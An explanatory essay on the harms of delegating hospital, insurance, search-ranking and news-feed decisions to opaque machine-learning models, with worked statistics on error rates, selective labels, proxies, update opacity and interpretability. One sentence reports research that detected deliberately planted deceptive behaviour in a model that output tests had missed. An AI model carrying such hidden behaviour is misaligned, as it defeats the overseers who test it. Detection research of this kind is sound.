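# Delegating institutional decisions to opaque AI in healthcare, search ranking and news feeds

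## The argument and the systems it is about

Hospitals, health insurers, search engines and social media platforms use machine-learning models to decide, or help decide, who receives treatment, which websites people find and what news they read. An institution delegates a decision to a model when it lets the model make the decision, or narrow or order the options so much that a person has little left to choose. Many of these models are opaque to the people they affect. A system is opaque to a person if that person cannot find out why it gave a particular output. Since the 1990s, philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have argued that delegating decisions to opaque systems harms people and that much of the harm goes unnoticed.

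Three invented cases illustrate the systems the argument is about. A woman is recovering from surgery. Every hour, hospital software turns her pulse, blood pressure and blood tests into a risk score, and it alerts a nurse if the score reaches 60. Her score is 52, so no alert goes out and the nurse attends to other patients. Overnight the patient develops an infection that an earlier examination might have caught. In the second case, a man runs a small website about repairing sewing machines. His pages drop from the first page of a search engine's results to the third, and he loses most of his visitors, though he has changed nothing. In the third, a retired teacher used to see her town newspaper's posts every morning on a social network. Her feed is now mostly videos, and she has not noticed that the newspaper's posts are gone.

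Each of them is a decision subject, a person whom a decision is about or affects. The patient will probably never learn that she had a score. The website owner knows something happened but can only guess why. The teacher doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

### Scores, thresholds and sorting

Most of the models at issue learn from past cases. Developers choose an outcome they can measure, such as transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and collect records of patients whose outcomes they know. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The trained model then gives each new patient a score, and a higher score means the patient more closely resembles those who were transferred to intensive care.

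Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan call this way of making decisions predictive optimization in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. Institutions can also automate decisions by having programmers write existing rules into software, or by training a model to imitate past staff decisions. Hand-written rules can do damage even without machine learning. In one system that assessed whether sick people qualified for a state-provided caregiver, an assessor recorded no foot problems on a person's form because the person was an amputee.

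Predictive optimization adds a proxy, a measurable quantity that a model learns to predict in place of what the institution cares about. The hospital wants to know who needs a nurse now, but its model predicts who will be transferred to intensive care. A committee that sets rules the traditional way debates which criteria should count and how much. With predictive optimization, any debate is mostly about which proxy to use, and the model learns the weights from the data.

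A score has an effect only when somebody attaches a consequence to it. The hospital sets a threshold, and the software raises an alert when a score is above it. People choose the threshold, partly based on how many alerts the staff can handle. Search engines and news feeds use ranking models, which score items and sort them, so a page's place depends on how its score compares with those of other pages. In *The Politics of Search*, written while she worked at both Stanford and Google, Granka (2010) describes the main ingredients of a search engine's score as the words on a page, the links to it from other sites, and the behavior of earlier searchers. If people click the third result more often than the two above it, the engine may move it up. The sewing-machine site can therefore drop in the ranking because searchers preferred another page, even if its own score hasn't changed.

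### Advising, filtering and deciding

Delegation comes in degrees. A model advises when a person sees its output alongside other evidence and can decide against it, as when a doctor reads a risk score next to the patient's chart. It filters when its output determines which cases or options reach a person, or in what order. It decides when its output takes effect without a person reviewing it first, as when an insurer's software approves a claim.

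The hospital would call its alerts advice, since a nurse may ignore them, but that label can mislead. The patient at 52 triggered no alert, so her case never came up. For her the software worked as a filter, and leaving someone out this way has the same effect as deciding against them. Even when a person looks at every case, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when one's own evidence should raise doubts) can turn advice into something close to a decision.

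### Measuring a model's errors

Suppose the hospital's software scores 1,000 patients, of whom 100 deteriorate the next day. The figures are invented.

| Score | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 100 (alert) | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| 30 to 59 (no alert) | 20 | 270 | 290 |
| 0 to 29 (no alert) | 20 | 540 | 560 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flags (60 of 100, or 60%). Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it correctly does not flag (810 of 900, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct (60 of 150, or 40%). Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly (870 of 1,000, or 87%). Accuracy alone can mislead, because software that never raised an alert would be 90% accurate.

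These numbers change with the threshold. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 30, sensitivity rises to 80%, specificity falls to 60%, and the nurses get 440 alerts instead of 150, of which only 18% are correct. Positive predictive value also depends on how common deterioration is. On a ward where 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, the original 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity would produce 6 true alerts and 99 false ones.

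The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes a model's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. The table gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If all scores within a band count as equal, the model ranks 59,400 pairs correctly and ties on 21,600, so the AUC is (59,400 + 10,800) / 90,000 = 0.78. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan put a typical model in practical use between 0.7 and 0.8, and note that this still leaves a substantial number of both false positives and false negatives.

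All of these measures are averages, which can hide large differences between groups of patients. Suppose half of the 100 deteriorating patients were over 80, and the model caught 40 of the 50 younger patients but only 20 of the 50 older ones. The hospital would report a sensitivity of 60%, although it was 80% for the younger group and 40% for the older.

The measures also leave it unclear what went wrong for the patient who scored 52. In her band, 20 of 290 people deteriorated, about 7%, so passing her over was defensible given the information the model had. One could call her case the model's error, or the kind of missed case that the hospital accepted when it set the threshold at 60.

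### The argument in six premises

The case against opaque delegation runs as follows.

1. The decisions of hospitals, insurers, search engines and social platforms change individual lives.
2. Models now make or steer many of these decisions.
3. The people who could object cannot learn why a model decided as it did.
4. The models err in patterns, so that mistakes fall more heavily on some people and cases than on others.
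5. Opacity and scale keep the errors from being noticed.
6. Nobody is effectively answerable for the errors.

The argument's conclusion is that delegation without explanation exposes people to harm that nobody sees or repairs, so institutions should limit it or set conditions on it.

Premises 2 to 5 are empirical, and each could be true in one field and false in another. Premise 1 is mostly empirical too, but deciding which effects are serious enough to matter takes a moral judgment. This premise keeps the argument from applying too widely. For example, banks use statistical models to spot credit card fraud. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that this troubles few people, because US law caps a cardholder's liability at $50 under certain conditions and the bank bears most of the cost of a mistake.

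Good survey evidence from hospitals supports premise 2. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed 2025 survey answers from 2,203 US hospitals, weighted to represent the country. Of these hospitals, 81% used some form of AI. About 70% used it to predict the course or risks of inpatients' illnesses, 59% to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up, and 41% to recommend treatments. However, the survey only counted which hospitals have such tools, so a hospital where staff only glance at a score counts the same as one where the score determines who gets a bed. The premise needs less support for search, because a ranking algorithm orders the results for every query.

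Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that much opacity is deliberate, with companies and agencies withholding information and citing trade secrets or the risk that people will game the system. They add that even when nobody can follow a model's inner workings, an institution can disclose a good deal about it, including the characteristics of its training data and the main design choices. If they are right, the "cannot" in premise 3 often reflects an institution's choice to withhold information rather than a mathematical limit. The premise is still true for the person denied that information, but the element of choice favors conditions on delegation over a ban.

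Premises 4 and 5 are in some tension, because errors that fall in a pattern should be easier to detect than random ones, at least for someone who holds the data and looks. Cofone and Strandburg base their proposal on this. They would have institutions disclose their error rates across groups, which reveals no trade secrets, and would treat large disparities as grounds for demanding an explanation and further disclosure. So premise 5 must be about who has the records and whether they have any reason to check, not about whether the errors can be detected. The argument depends heavily on this premise, because without it opaque models are merely fallible, like the other methods hospitals use.

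Premise 6 involves both a factual question, whether anyone explains a bad decision, and a moral one, who ought to. Answerability here is broader than legal liability. A hospital's insurer can pay compensation without anyone explaining why the patient at 52 got no visit. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people often confuse responsibility with legal liability.

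The "should" in the conclusion also needs a moral assumption that the six premises leave unstated, namely that institutions with power over people owe them reasons, or at least a working way to get mistakes corrected. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) contains a strong version, on which even accurate outcomes look arbitrary to people who cannot tell why a system acted. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan base this duty on how bureaucracies work. Institutions set up procedures for giving reasons and hearing challenges because the minds of human decision-makers are hard to inspect, and on this account the same duties apply when a model takes over the work of an office. Someone who thinks that people are owed only the most accurate decision available can accept all six premises and still reject the conclusion.

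### How the argument developed

Premise 6 came first, in 1996, when the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* that computers were eroding accountability, and named four barriers to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates these barriers for machine learning. So many people contribute to a system that nobody can isolate who was at fault. Developers treat "bugs" as a natural hazard. People blame the computer, which cannot bear blame. Software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them.

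Machine learning has made the excuse about bugs more respectable. Cooper and colleagues describe a hypothetical skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. As long as it performs as promised, its developers can say of any missed cancer that they expected some misses. That answer might have looked like a dodge in 1996, but it is now also a correct description of how the system works.

Nissenbaum and Lucas Introna extended the worry to search engines in 2000. *Searching Web Equality*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of their article, quoted an estimate that the web then held some 800 million pages. In *Shaping the web* (reprinted in 2007), they argued that search engines systematically favor some kinds of sites and exclude others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident, and they doubted that market competition would correct this. They wanted public oversight and disclosure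 of how the engines rank pages. A decade later Granka found that search had developed largely without either. She thought it was better not to disclose the exact formula, because spammers would gain more from it than searchers would, and rival engines could copy it until they all returned the same results. Her employer had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but her point about spam is serious.

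The legal scholar Frank Pasquale gave the argument its best-known image, the black box, in *The Black Box Society* (2015). He treated reputation scoring, search and finance as fields in which secret algorithms hold power over people, and called for an "intelligible society" in which the key decisions of major firms are fair and open to criticism. He also worried that people's trust in algorithms helps hide the past discrimination those algorithms may rest on, which is an early form of premise 5. By 2017 machine-learning researchers were voicing similar concerns about their own products. In the Quartz article *AI is now so complex its creators can't trust why it makes decisions*, Jason Yosinski, then at Uber, said, "We don't want to accept arbitrary decisions by entities, people or AIs." The article listed health care and Facebook's selection of news among the uses at stake.

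In a review of *The Black Box Society*, the philosopher Alan Rubel (2016) doubted that the image of the black box unites the book's cases. Obscurity in search matters largely because Google and Apple dominate their markets, he wrote, and obscurity in finance because the industry is huge and lightly regulated, so the cases may have little in common besides the obscurity. The six premises partly answer this doubt, because according to them opacity hides errors in every field, and we can check whether it does so in a given one. Rubel also separated two reasons for wanting transparency. One is that it gets bad practices fixed, in which case a competent regulator with access to the hospital's records might do more for the patient at 52 than any explanation addressed to her. The other is that secret scoring is disrespectful in itself, in which case she is owed the explanation even if it changes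 nothing.

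## Kinds of opacity and who is kept from knowing

Suppose the patient who scored 52 recovers, learns that the hospital's software scored her, and asks why her score wasn't higher. Under Premise 3, she will get no answer. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) gives three reasons why she might not get one.

When software helps decide a patient's care, the company that sold it may keep the code secret. If the company hands over the code, the patient probably can't read it, since few patients can program. If the model is large, even a programmer who reads every line may be unable to explain the software's result to the patient. Training sets a model's weights to reduce error, and nothing in that process makes the steps of the calculation match steps in human reasoning, such as noticing that a pulse is rising while the temperature stays normal.

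A law or a court order can end secrecy, and an expert working for the patient can make up for her lack of training, but neither helps with the mismatch between the calculation and human reasoning. Cofone and Strandburg think people often overstate this obstacle. In response to the worry that disclosure invites gaming, they count behavior as gaming only if it wins someone an outcome they don't deserve. The owner of the sewing-machine site would be gaming the search engine if he hid popular search terms in his pages, but not if he learned that the engine ranks clear instructions higher and wrote clearer ones. They also distinguish competitors, who might copy a formula, from patients, who only want to check it. Whatever test the law applies to trade secrets, a company can often tell patients or the public things that would be of little use to a rival.

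### Opaque to whom

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a standard definition, under which a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning everything that bears on whether to believe the result. The definition usefully makes opacity relative to a person and a time, but a person must know a great deal before a process stops being opaque to them. A laboratory's potassium test would be opaque to a nurse who can't explain how the analyzer works, yet nobody thinks she should stop using blood tests for that reason.

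Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, favors a revised definition of opacity that Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018. They define a process as opaque to someone who cannot access and survey all the steps of its justification. For example, someone refused a credit card by their bank wants to know what justified the refusal, and they could not learn this from a list of its causes. Müller adds that people need only some degree of justification, more when the stakes are higher, and that the people who use the system should be the ones able to give it. In healthcare, this means the hospital should be able to give a patient the justification, but its software doesn't have to.

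Müller then sorts opacity by who lacks the relevant knowledge. Opacity is shallow when the institution could find out why the system gave an output but doesn't tell the person affected. In the standard "black box" case, even the experts can't work out why. Opacity is deep when no expert could work out everything a body of data might reveal. For example, a hospital that releases records without names can report what today's methods extract from them, but not what someone will extract in ten years or by combining them with another dataset, and a rare diagnosis may be enough to identify a patient.

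Deep opacity is a serious problem for informed consent, but it gives little support to premise 3, because the patient at 52 is asking about a calculation that has already happened. Müller describes a partial remedy, differential privacy, in which an institution adds calibrated random noise to its answers or to the data it collects, so that queries to the database should not reveal an individual's private data.

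Shallow and standard opacity matter more here, and they differ in who knows what. The table below describes a typical case in which a hospital buys a risk model from an outside company.

| Who | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Decision subject (the patient) | Her symptoms and her chart | The knowledge that a score exists, its value, the threshold and the reason |
| Front-line user (the nurse) | The alerts, and the patients in front of her | The reason for a score, and notice that the model has changed |
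| Deploying institution (the hospital) | Alert logs and its patients' outcomes | The weights and training data, if the seller keeps them |
| Regulator | Documents the developer submitted | Day-to-day records from each hospital |
| Developer | The weights, training data and test results | A readable reason for a large model's output, and what later happened to patients |

No one in this table has all the information needed to answer the patient. The hospital knows which patients deteriorated and the developer knows how the model scored them, so finding a pattern in the errors requires information from both. Search engines and social platforms mostly build their own ranking models, so the same company holds the weights and the records. Their opacity is therefore more often shallow, at least for questions the company could answer from its own data.

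### When the model changes

A nurse who has worked with the alerts for a year may not need to know how they work. She knows that the software overreacts to patients in pain and that a jump of 15 points usually reflects a real change in the patient's condition. That knowledge goes out of date if the developer retrains the model.

Update opacity occurs when expert users can't tell why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Hatherley named the problem in 2025, and Ferrario and Hatherley examine it in *Update Opacity* (2026). Sometimes nobody kept the records that would explain the difference. In other cases, the records are in a technical document that a doctor has no time to open during an emergency, or are written in terms she doesn't understand.

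The main example is an invented system for sorting stroke patients. It uses brain scans, a stroke severity score, the time symptoms began and the patient's age to recommend treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist stroke center, or monitoring them. Doctors have minutes to act on the recommendation. After eight months, a firmware upgrade changes the images from the network's CT scanners, so the developer retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its threshold. The AUC rises slightly, and the system improves on every overall measure. It also stays within the limits set when it was assessed under the EU's AI Act, so the update triggers no new assessment.

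But the retraining has changed how heavily the model weighs blood-flow scans. The system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate severity scores. Borderline cases switch between "treat" and "transfer" more often, and experienced staff notice a different pattern of alerts at night. Four days after the update, a junior doctor who doesn't know about it follows a recommendation to monitor a patient who should have gone to the stroke center, and the patient gets worse. The developer can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

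If the new version in the example recommends transfer more readily for older patients, a doctor who had known this might have put even more trust in its advice to monitor. Telling users that a model has changed won't help unless they also learn how the change applies to the case in front of them.

Ferrario and Hatherley don't want developers to announce every update, because users would stop reading. They propose a rule. Let m(t) be a list of measurements of the system at time t, and let t₀ be the day the hospital started using it. The developer must inform users of an update at time t if

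Δ(m(t₀), m(t)) > ε,

where Δ measures how far apart the two lists are and ε is a threshold chosen for the setting. The simplest Δ adds up the absolute differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ε is 0.05, the AUC goes from 0.90 to 0.91, and the share of patients over 75 whom the system recommends for transfer goes from 0.20 to 0.29. The distance is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, so a notice goes out. In the authors' design it would appear on the triage screen itself, naming the group affected, with a comparison one tap away and a full record for auditors.

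Because each version is compared with the first day's rather than the previous one, a developer can't avoid disclosure by making many small changes. But the rule depends on which measurements are listed. If the list contained only the AUC, the distance would be 0.01 and the doctors would not be told. Someone has to suspect in advance that older patients might fare differently and measure their results separately.

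### Three hard cases

The definitions classify a system differently when it is secret but simple, or complex but public. Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adds two terms. A model is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. It is training-opaque if they can't say how its training data produced its weights.

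The first example is a hypothetical insurer that gives each customer two points for every hospital stay in the past year and one for every regular medication, and sends anyone with more than six points to a reviewer. Because the insurer keeps the formula secret, a customer with two stays and three medications doesn't know that her seven points are why a reviewer is looking at her file, although a clerk could explain it in a sentence. The system contains no machine learning and is transparent to the insurer, but it is opaque to her.

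A simple form doesn't guarantee transparency, however. Søgaard's test is to take a model that everyone finds easy to follow, add one property, and see whether it becomes opaque. A decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules learned from data, is easy to follow with four branches, but nobody could keep track of one with millions. He concludes that size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque. It doesn't make the model training-opaque, because one can still work out any single number in it from the data.

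Suppose a developer publishes all the weights of a large neural network that predicts deterioration. The network is still inference-opaque. It is probably training-opaque too, since two copies of a network that see the same data in a different order respond to different examples. But anyone with the skill and the hardware can now run it. An expert working for the patient could enter the patient's readings, raise the pulse by ten beats, and see whether the score passes 60. That would show whether the faster pulse would have brought a nurse, but not how the network arrived at 52. With enough patient records, the expert could also count the network's misses by age.

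An outsider can do none of this with the insurer's formula, which is simple but secret. When the concern is unnoticed harm, secrecy can therefore be a worse obstacle than complexity, because outsiders can at least test an unexplained model if its weights are open.

The last case lies in between. A social network publishes the code of its ranking system, as X has done for its feed, but in this example keeps the trained weights and the data. Suppose the code shows that a post's score is

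a × (probability of a like) + b × (probability of a reply),

without giving a or b. Post A has probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01, and post B has 0.04 and 0.03. If a and b are both 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A comes first. If b is 10, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.34, and the order reverses. The same public code is consistent with both feeds. A trained model also produces the probabilities themselves, and readers can't see that either. The town newspaper would learn that replies can count for something, which is worth knowing, but not why its posts disappeared.

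Of these three systems, only the network with published weights presents an obstacle that its owner couldn't remove by releasing what it already has.

### Answers without explanations

Medicine has long relied on drugs that nobody could explain. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain points to the leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, which lists its mechanism as unknown. Companies find many drugs by trying substances on animals and then on people, and they sell the ones that work. Aspirin dates from 1897, but researchers did not explain how it works until 1995. Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for using an answer now and putting off understanding it, perhaps forever. He thinks machine learning spreads this practice from drug discovery to many other fields.

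Zittrain gives three reasons to worry. The first is that it is hard to predict when something will fail without a theory of why it works. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, but Google's image classifier labeled it guacamole. Researchers have misled classifiers of skin lesions in a similar way, and he notes that insurance payments could give someone a motive to try it.

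Systems that work well alone can also go wrong together. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two booksellers on Amazon asking $1.7 million and $2.1 million for an ordinary used book about flies. One seller repeatedly set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other repeatedly set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.27, enough to take a $50 book past $1.7 million in about 44 rounds. Neither rule was absurd, and Eisen found the cause with simple arithmetic. When thousands of learned models react to one another's output, perhaps nobody can trace the cause of a failure.

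Zittrain worries most that answers will displace theory. Companies hold much of the data and can be content with predictions that work. If research funding follows them, fewer people will look for explanations, and intellectual debt will grow where academics can't see it.

He thinks accepting such answers is often worth the debt, and that only a pedant would turn down a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown. He wants society to keep track of where it has taken on this debt, and to worry more about health predictions than about pizza recipes. The drug analogy only partly supports his view. Regulators approve an unexplained drug after trials on people, and the pill contains the same molecule the following year. A hospital that relies on an unexplained model needs comparable evidence that it works, and needs to know when the developer has replaced it.

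### What researchers can recover from large models

Interpretability researchers try to reduce this debt by working out what happens inside trained models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. A single artificial neuron in such a model often takes part in many unrelated tasks, so examining neurons one by one reveals little. The team therefore trained a second, more readable model to imitate parts of the first. It has 30 million "features", components that are mostly inactive and often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas.

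They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completed with "Austin". They traced how its features influenced one another and found a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. To test this path, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California ones, and its output changed to "Sacramento". This is good causal evidence that the model used an intermediate step. It also used a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the intermediate step is only part of the explanation.

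The team reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes cover a small part of what the model does. They used the model's attention patterns, which move information between words, without explaining them. They also traced the path in the imitation, which may reach the same output by a different route than the model does.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of the field, finds these problems still unsolved. Training an imitation of this kind for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and it isn't yet feasible for the largest models. More computing power might fix that, but it wouldn't settle which explanation is right. In 2023, researchers published an account of how small networks trained on a type of algebra problem solve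 it. Others offered a rival account in 2024, and in 2025 a third group showed that both were incomplete, even though researchers could examine these toy networks thoroughly.

Partial methods can still catch things that ordinary testing misses. Barez and colleagues cite work in which researchers used a model's internal activity to detect deliberately planted deceptive behavior that standard tests of its outputs had not revealed. But reading a signal inside a model doesn't necessarily reveal the cause of its behavior. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) found that the components where a behavior is easiest to see are not necessarily the ones where a change has the most effect. Asking the model doesn't settle the cause either. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cautions that a model's report about its own workings is another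 output and doesn't prove that it has access to them.

Another approach is to build the explanation in from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. The model computes each word from a layer of concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000, plus a remainder for whatever the concepts don't capture. Together, these contributions add up exactly to the score for each possible word, so a user can see how much each concept counted. The model can also trace an output to parts of the input and to similar training data. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of comparable models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The company is reporting on its own product, but the result weakens the assumption that capable models have to be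 opaque. It is still hard to follow how the rest of the network decides which concepts apply.

Most of this research concerns language models rather than risk scores or news feeds. Tracing a model's internal steps also requires access to its internals, which the patient and her nurse don't have and the hospital may not have either. Even if the developer traced how the model produced her score of 52, she would learn the reason only if the developer chose to tell her or someone could compel it to.

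## How a model's errors go unnoticed

An explanation helps the patient who scored 52 only if she asks for one, and she will ask only if she suspects a mistake. Under Premise 5, opacity and scale keep people from suspecting mistakes. A model's errors can go unnoticed in at least seven ways, and some of these ways have little to do with opacity.

### Outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a clinic's software reads each patient's chart and suggests referrals to specialists. It suggests none for a woman with months of joint pain, so her doctor prescribes painkillers and she goes home content. If an insurer had refused to pay for a specialist, she would have had a letter to dispute, but she can't object to a missing referral unless she knows that one was possible. The retired teacher has the same problem with her news feed, which is full whether or not it includes the town newspaper. If the clinic's software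 logs only the suggestions it makes, the clinic may not notice the missing referral either.

An institution that checks its model for errors may be using data that the model has already filtered. Suppose a hospital's model estimates the risk of a blood clot in the lungs, and the hospital scans only patients with high scores. It scans 200 of 1,000 patients and finds 40 with clots. Another 24 of the 800 patients it doesn't scan also have clots. Some of them recover on their own, and some die at home of what looks like heart failure. The hospital's records therefore show a sensitivity of 100% (40 of 40 clots), but the true sensitivity is about 63% (40 of 64).

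A hospital's data have selective labels when it records outcomes only for the cases it chose to act on. Doctors who order scans on their own judgment have the same problem, since they never hear about most of the clots they didn't look for. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) warns that a label in a medical dataset may reflect undertesting rather than disease. If doctors test one group of patients less often, that group looks healthier in the data, and a model that learns from the data may recommend even fewer tests for it.

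The hospital could estimate how many clots it misses by scanning a random 100 of the 800 low scorers. It would expect to find about 3 clots, which would suggest about 24 in the whole group. But the scans are expensive and would expose people the model rates as low risk to radiation, and a hospital with a recorded sensitivity of 100% has no obvious reason to do them.

### Decisions that change the evidence

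With feedback, the hospital has the outcome that selective labels leave missing, but the model's own output helped cause it. Suppose a model predicts which patients with severe brain injuries will not recover. It flags 50, their doctors withdraw life support, and all 50 die, although five would have recovered with treatment. The hospital's records show 50 correct predictions out of 50, and if the developer retrains the model on those records, it will become more confident about similar patients.

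Feedback can also make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose a nurse responds to an alert and finds an infection early, so the patient never needs intensive care. A developer who judges alerts by whether the patient was later transferred to intensive care will count that alert as false.

In search, a result gets feedback only from the people who see it. Say that 1,000 people search for help with a sewing machine and all of them see the top result, but only 10 reach a repairman's site on the third page. If a tenth of the people who see each result click on it, the top result gets 100 clicks and the repairman's site gets one. A ranking model that learned from raw clicks would treat his site as a hundred times less popular, although people who saw the two results clicked on them at the same rate.

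### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

The hospital in the running example uses transfer to intensive care as its proxy for needing a nurse. Suppose its doctors rarely transfer very frail patients over 85, because they think intensive care would do them more harm than good. The model learns this and gives such patients low scores. These patients do stay on the ward, so the predictions are accurate, but the patients need a nurse at least as much as anyone else. Every measure the hospital computes compares the scores with transfers, so none will reveal the problem.

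Adding more data can make this worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives an example from criminal justice, where courts want to predict crime but can only observe arrests. If two people have the same number of past arrests and one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each offense there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If where people live has little effect on whether they offend, that person will probably also commit fewer crimes in future. But they are more likely to be arrested again, because the police are still there. Including neighborhood in the model therefore makes it better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime.

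They turn this into a test. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the information the model already has and Z the piece of information someone wants to add. If, on average,

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs,

then leaving Z out gives better predictions of Y, provided the model's prediction is linear in Z. In the hospital, Z would be age. Among patients with the same vital signs, greater age goes with more need for a nurse but fewer transfers, so the hospital would do better to leave age out. The trouble is that applying the test requires some knowledge of Y, and institutions mostly use proxies because they don't have it. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual advice to add more data holds.

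Fairness checks don't solve this problem, because they usually use the same proxy. Adebamowo and colleagues point out that a model can be accurate, reproducible and formally fair while predicting the wrong thing. The best-known medical example is an algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs.

### Averages and the groups inside them

A good average can hide a model's poor results for some groups of patients. Most hospitals would think to check the results for older patients, but other groups are easier to miss. Suppose 5% of the patients who deteriorate take a drug that slows the heart. Their pulse doesn't rise when they get an infection, and the model relies heavily on pulse, so it catches only 20% of them, compared with 62% of the other patients. Of 1,000 deteriorating patients, it catches 599, which the hospital reports as 60%.

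To find the gap, someone has to think of dividing patients by whether they take that drug. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, most of them with few patients, and an analyst who tries them all will find many differences due to chance.

### Twenty deaths in 200 hospitals

A harmful error can be too small for anyone to notice in the cases they see. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same triage model on 500 patients each in a year, or 100,000 in total. In a subgroup that makes up 5% of patients, the model raises the death rate from 2.0% to 2.4%. Of the 5,000 patients in the subgroup, 120 die instead of 100, but each hospital treats only about 25 of these patients.

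Each hospital has 25 patients from the subgroup and would expect 0.5 deaths among them without the model (a rate of 2.0%) and 0.6 with it (2.4%). By chance, about 60% of the hospitals would have no deaths in the subgroup at the lower rate and about 54% at the higher rate, so a doctor at one hospital could not detect the increase from that hospital's deaths alone.

Now suppose somebody pools the records. If each patient dies independently with probability p, the number of deaths among n patients has a standard deviation of

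√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 9.9.

The 20 extra deaths are about two standard deviations, roughly where researchers start to take a difference seriously. The table gives the same calculation for three ways of looking at the data. All three calculations use an assumed death rate of 2.0% for the other 95% of patients.

| Records examined | Expected deaths without the model | Expected deaths with it | Excess in standard deviations |
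|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, subgroup only | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| All 200 hospitals, all patients | 2,000 | 2,020 | 0.45 |
| All 200 hospitals, subgroup only | 100 | 120 | 2.0 |

Detecting the error requires both pooling records across hospitals and examining the right subgroup. A single hospital would need 196 years of its own records to reach two standard deviations.

Even the last row is optimistic. The actual count varies around 120, so a standard test at the 5% level would detect the excess only about half the time. The calculation also takes the 2.0% baseline as known. If the analyst had to estimate it from 5,000 similar patients whose hospitals didn't use the model, the excess would shrink to about 1.4 standard deviations. And if she tested 20 subgroups because she didn't know which one to suspect, she would expect one false alarm, so she would want stronger evidence. For an excess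 of three standard deviations, she would need about 11,000 patients from the subgroup, or 220,000 patients in all.

None of this makes the deaths less real. Twenty deaths in one hospital would bring an investigation.

### Losing the second opinion

People often discover an error because somebody else decides differently. For example, a second doctor orders a scan that the first did not, or a sewing-machine site that one search engine ranks low appears on another's first page. When many institutions rely on the same model or similar ones, which is called algorithmic monoculture, their decisions are less likely to differ, so people are less likely to notice errors this way.

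*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten excellent job candidates. If all three reject the same two, those two are left without a job, but if each rejects a different pair, every candidate is still accepted by at least two companies. Each company's error rate is 20% either way, so an audit of any one company wouldn't reveal which had happened. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued that an arbitrary rule at one employer may be morally tolerable, but the same rule across a whole sector can shut a person out of a broad range of opportunities.

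Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, propose measuring shared failures by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. For the three companies that reject the same two people out of ten, the observed share is 0.2 and the expected share is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so the ratio is 25.

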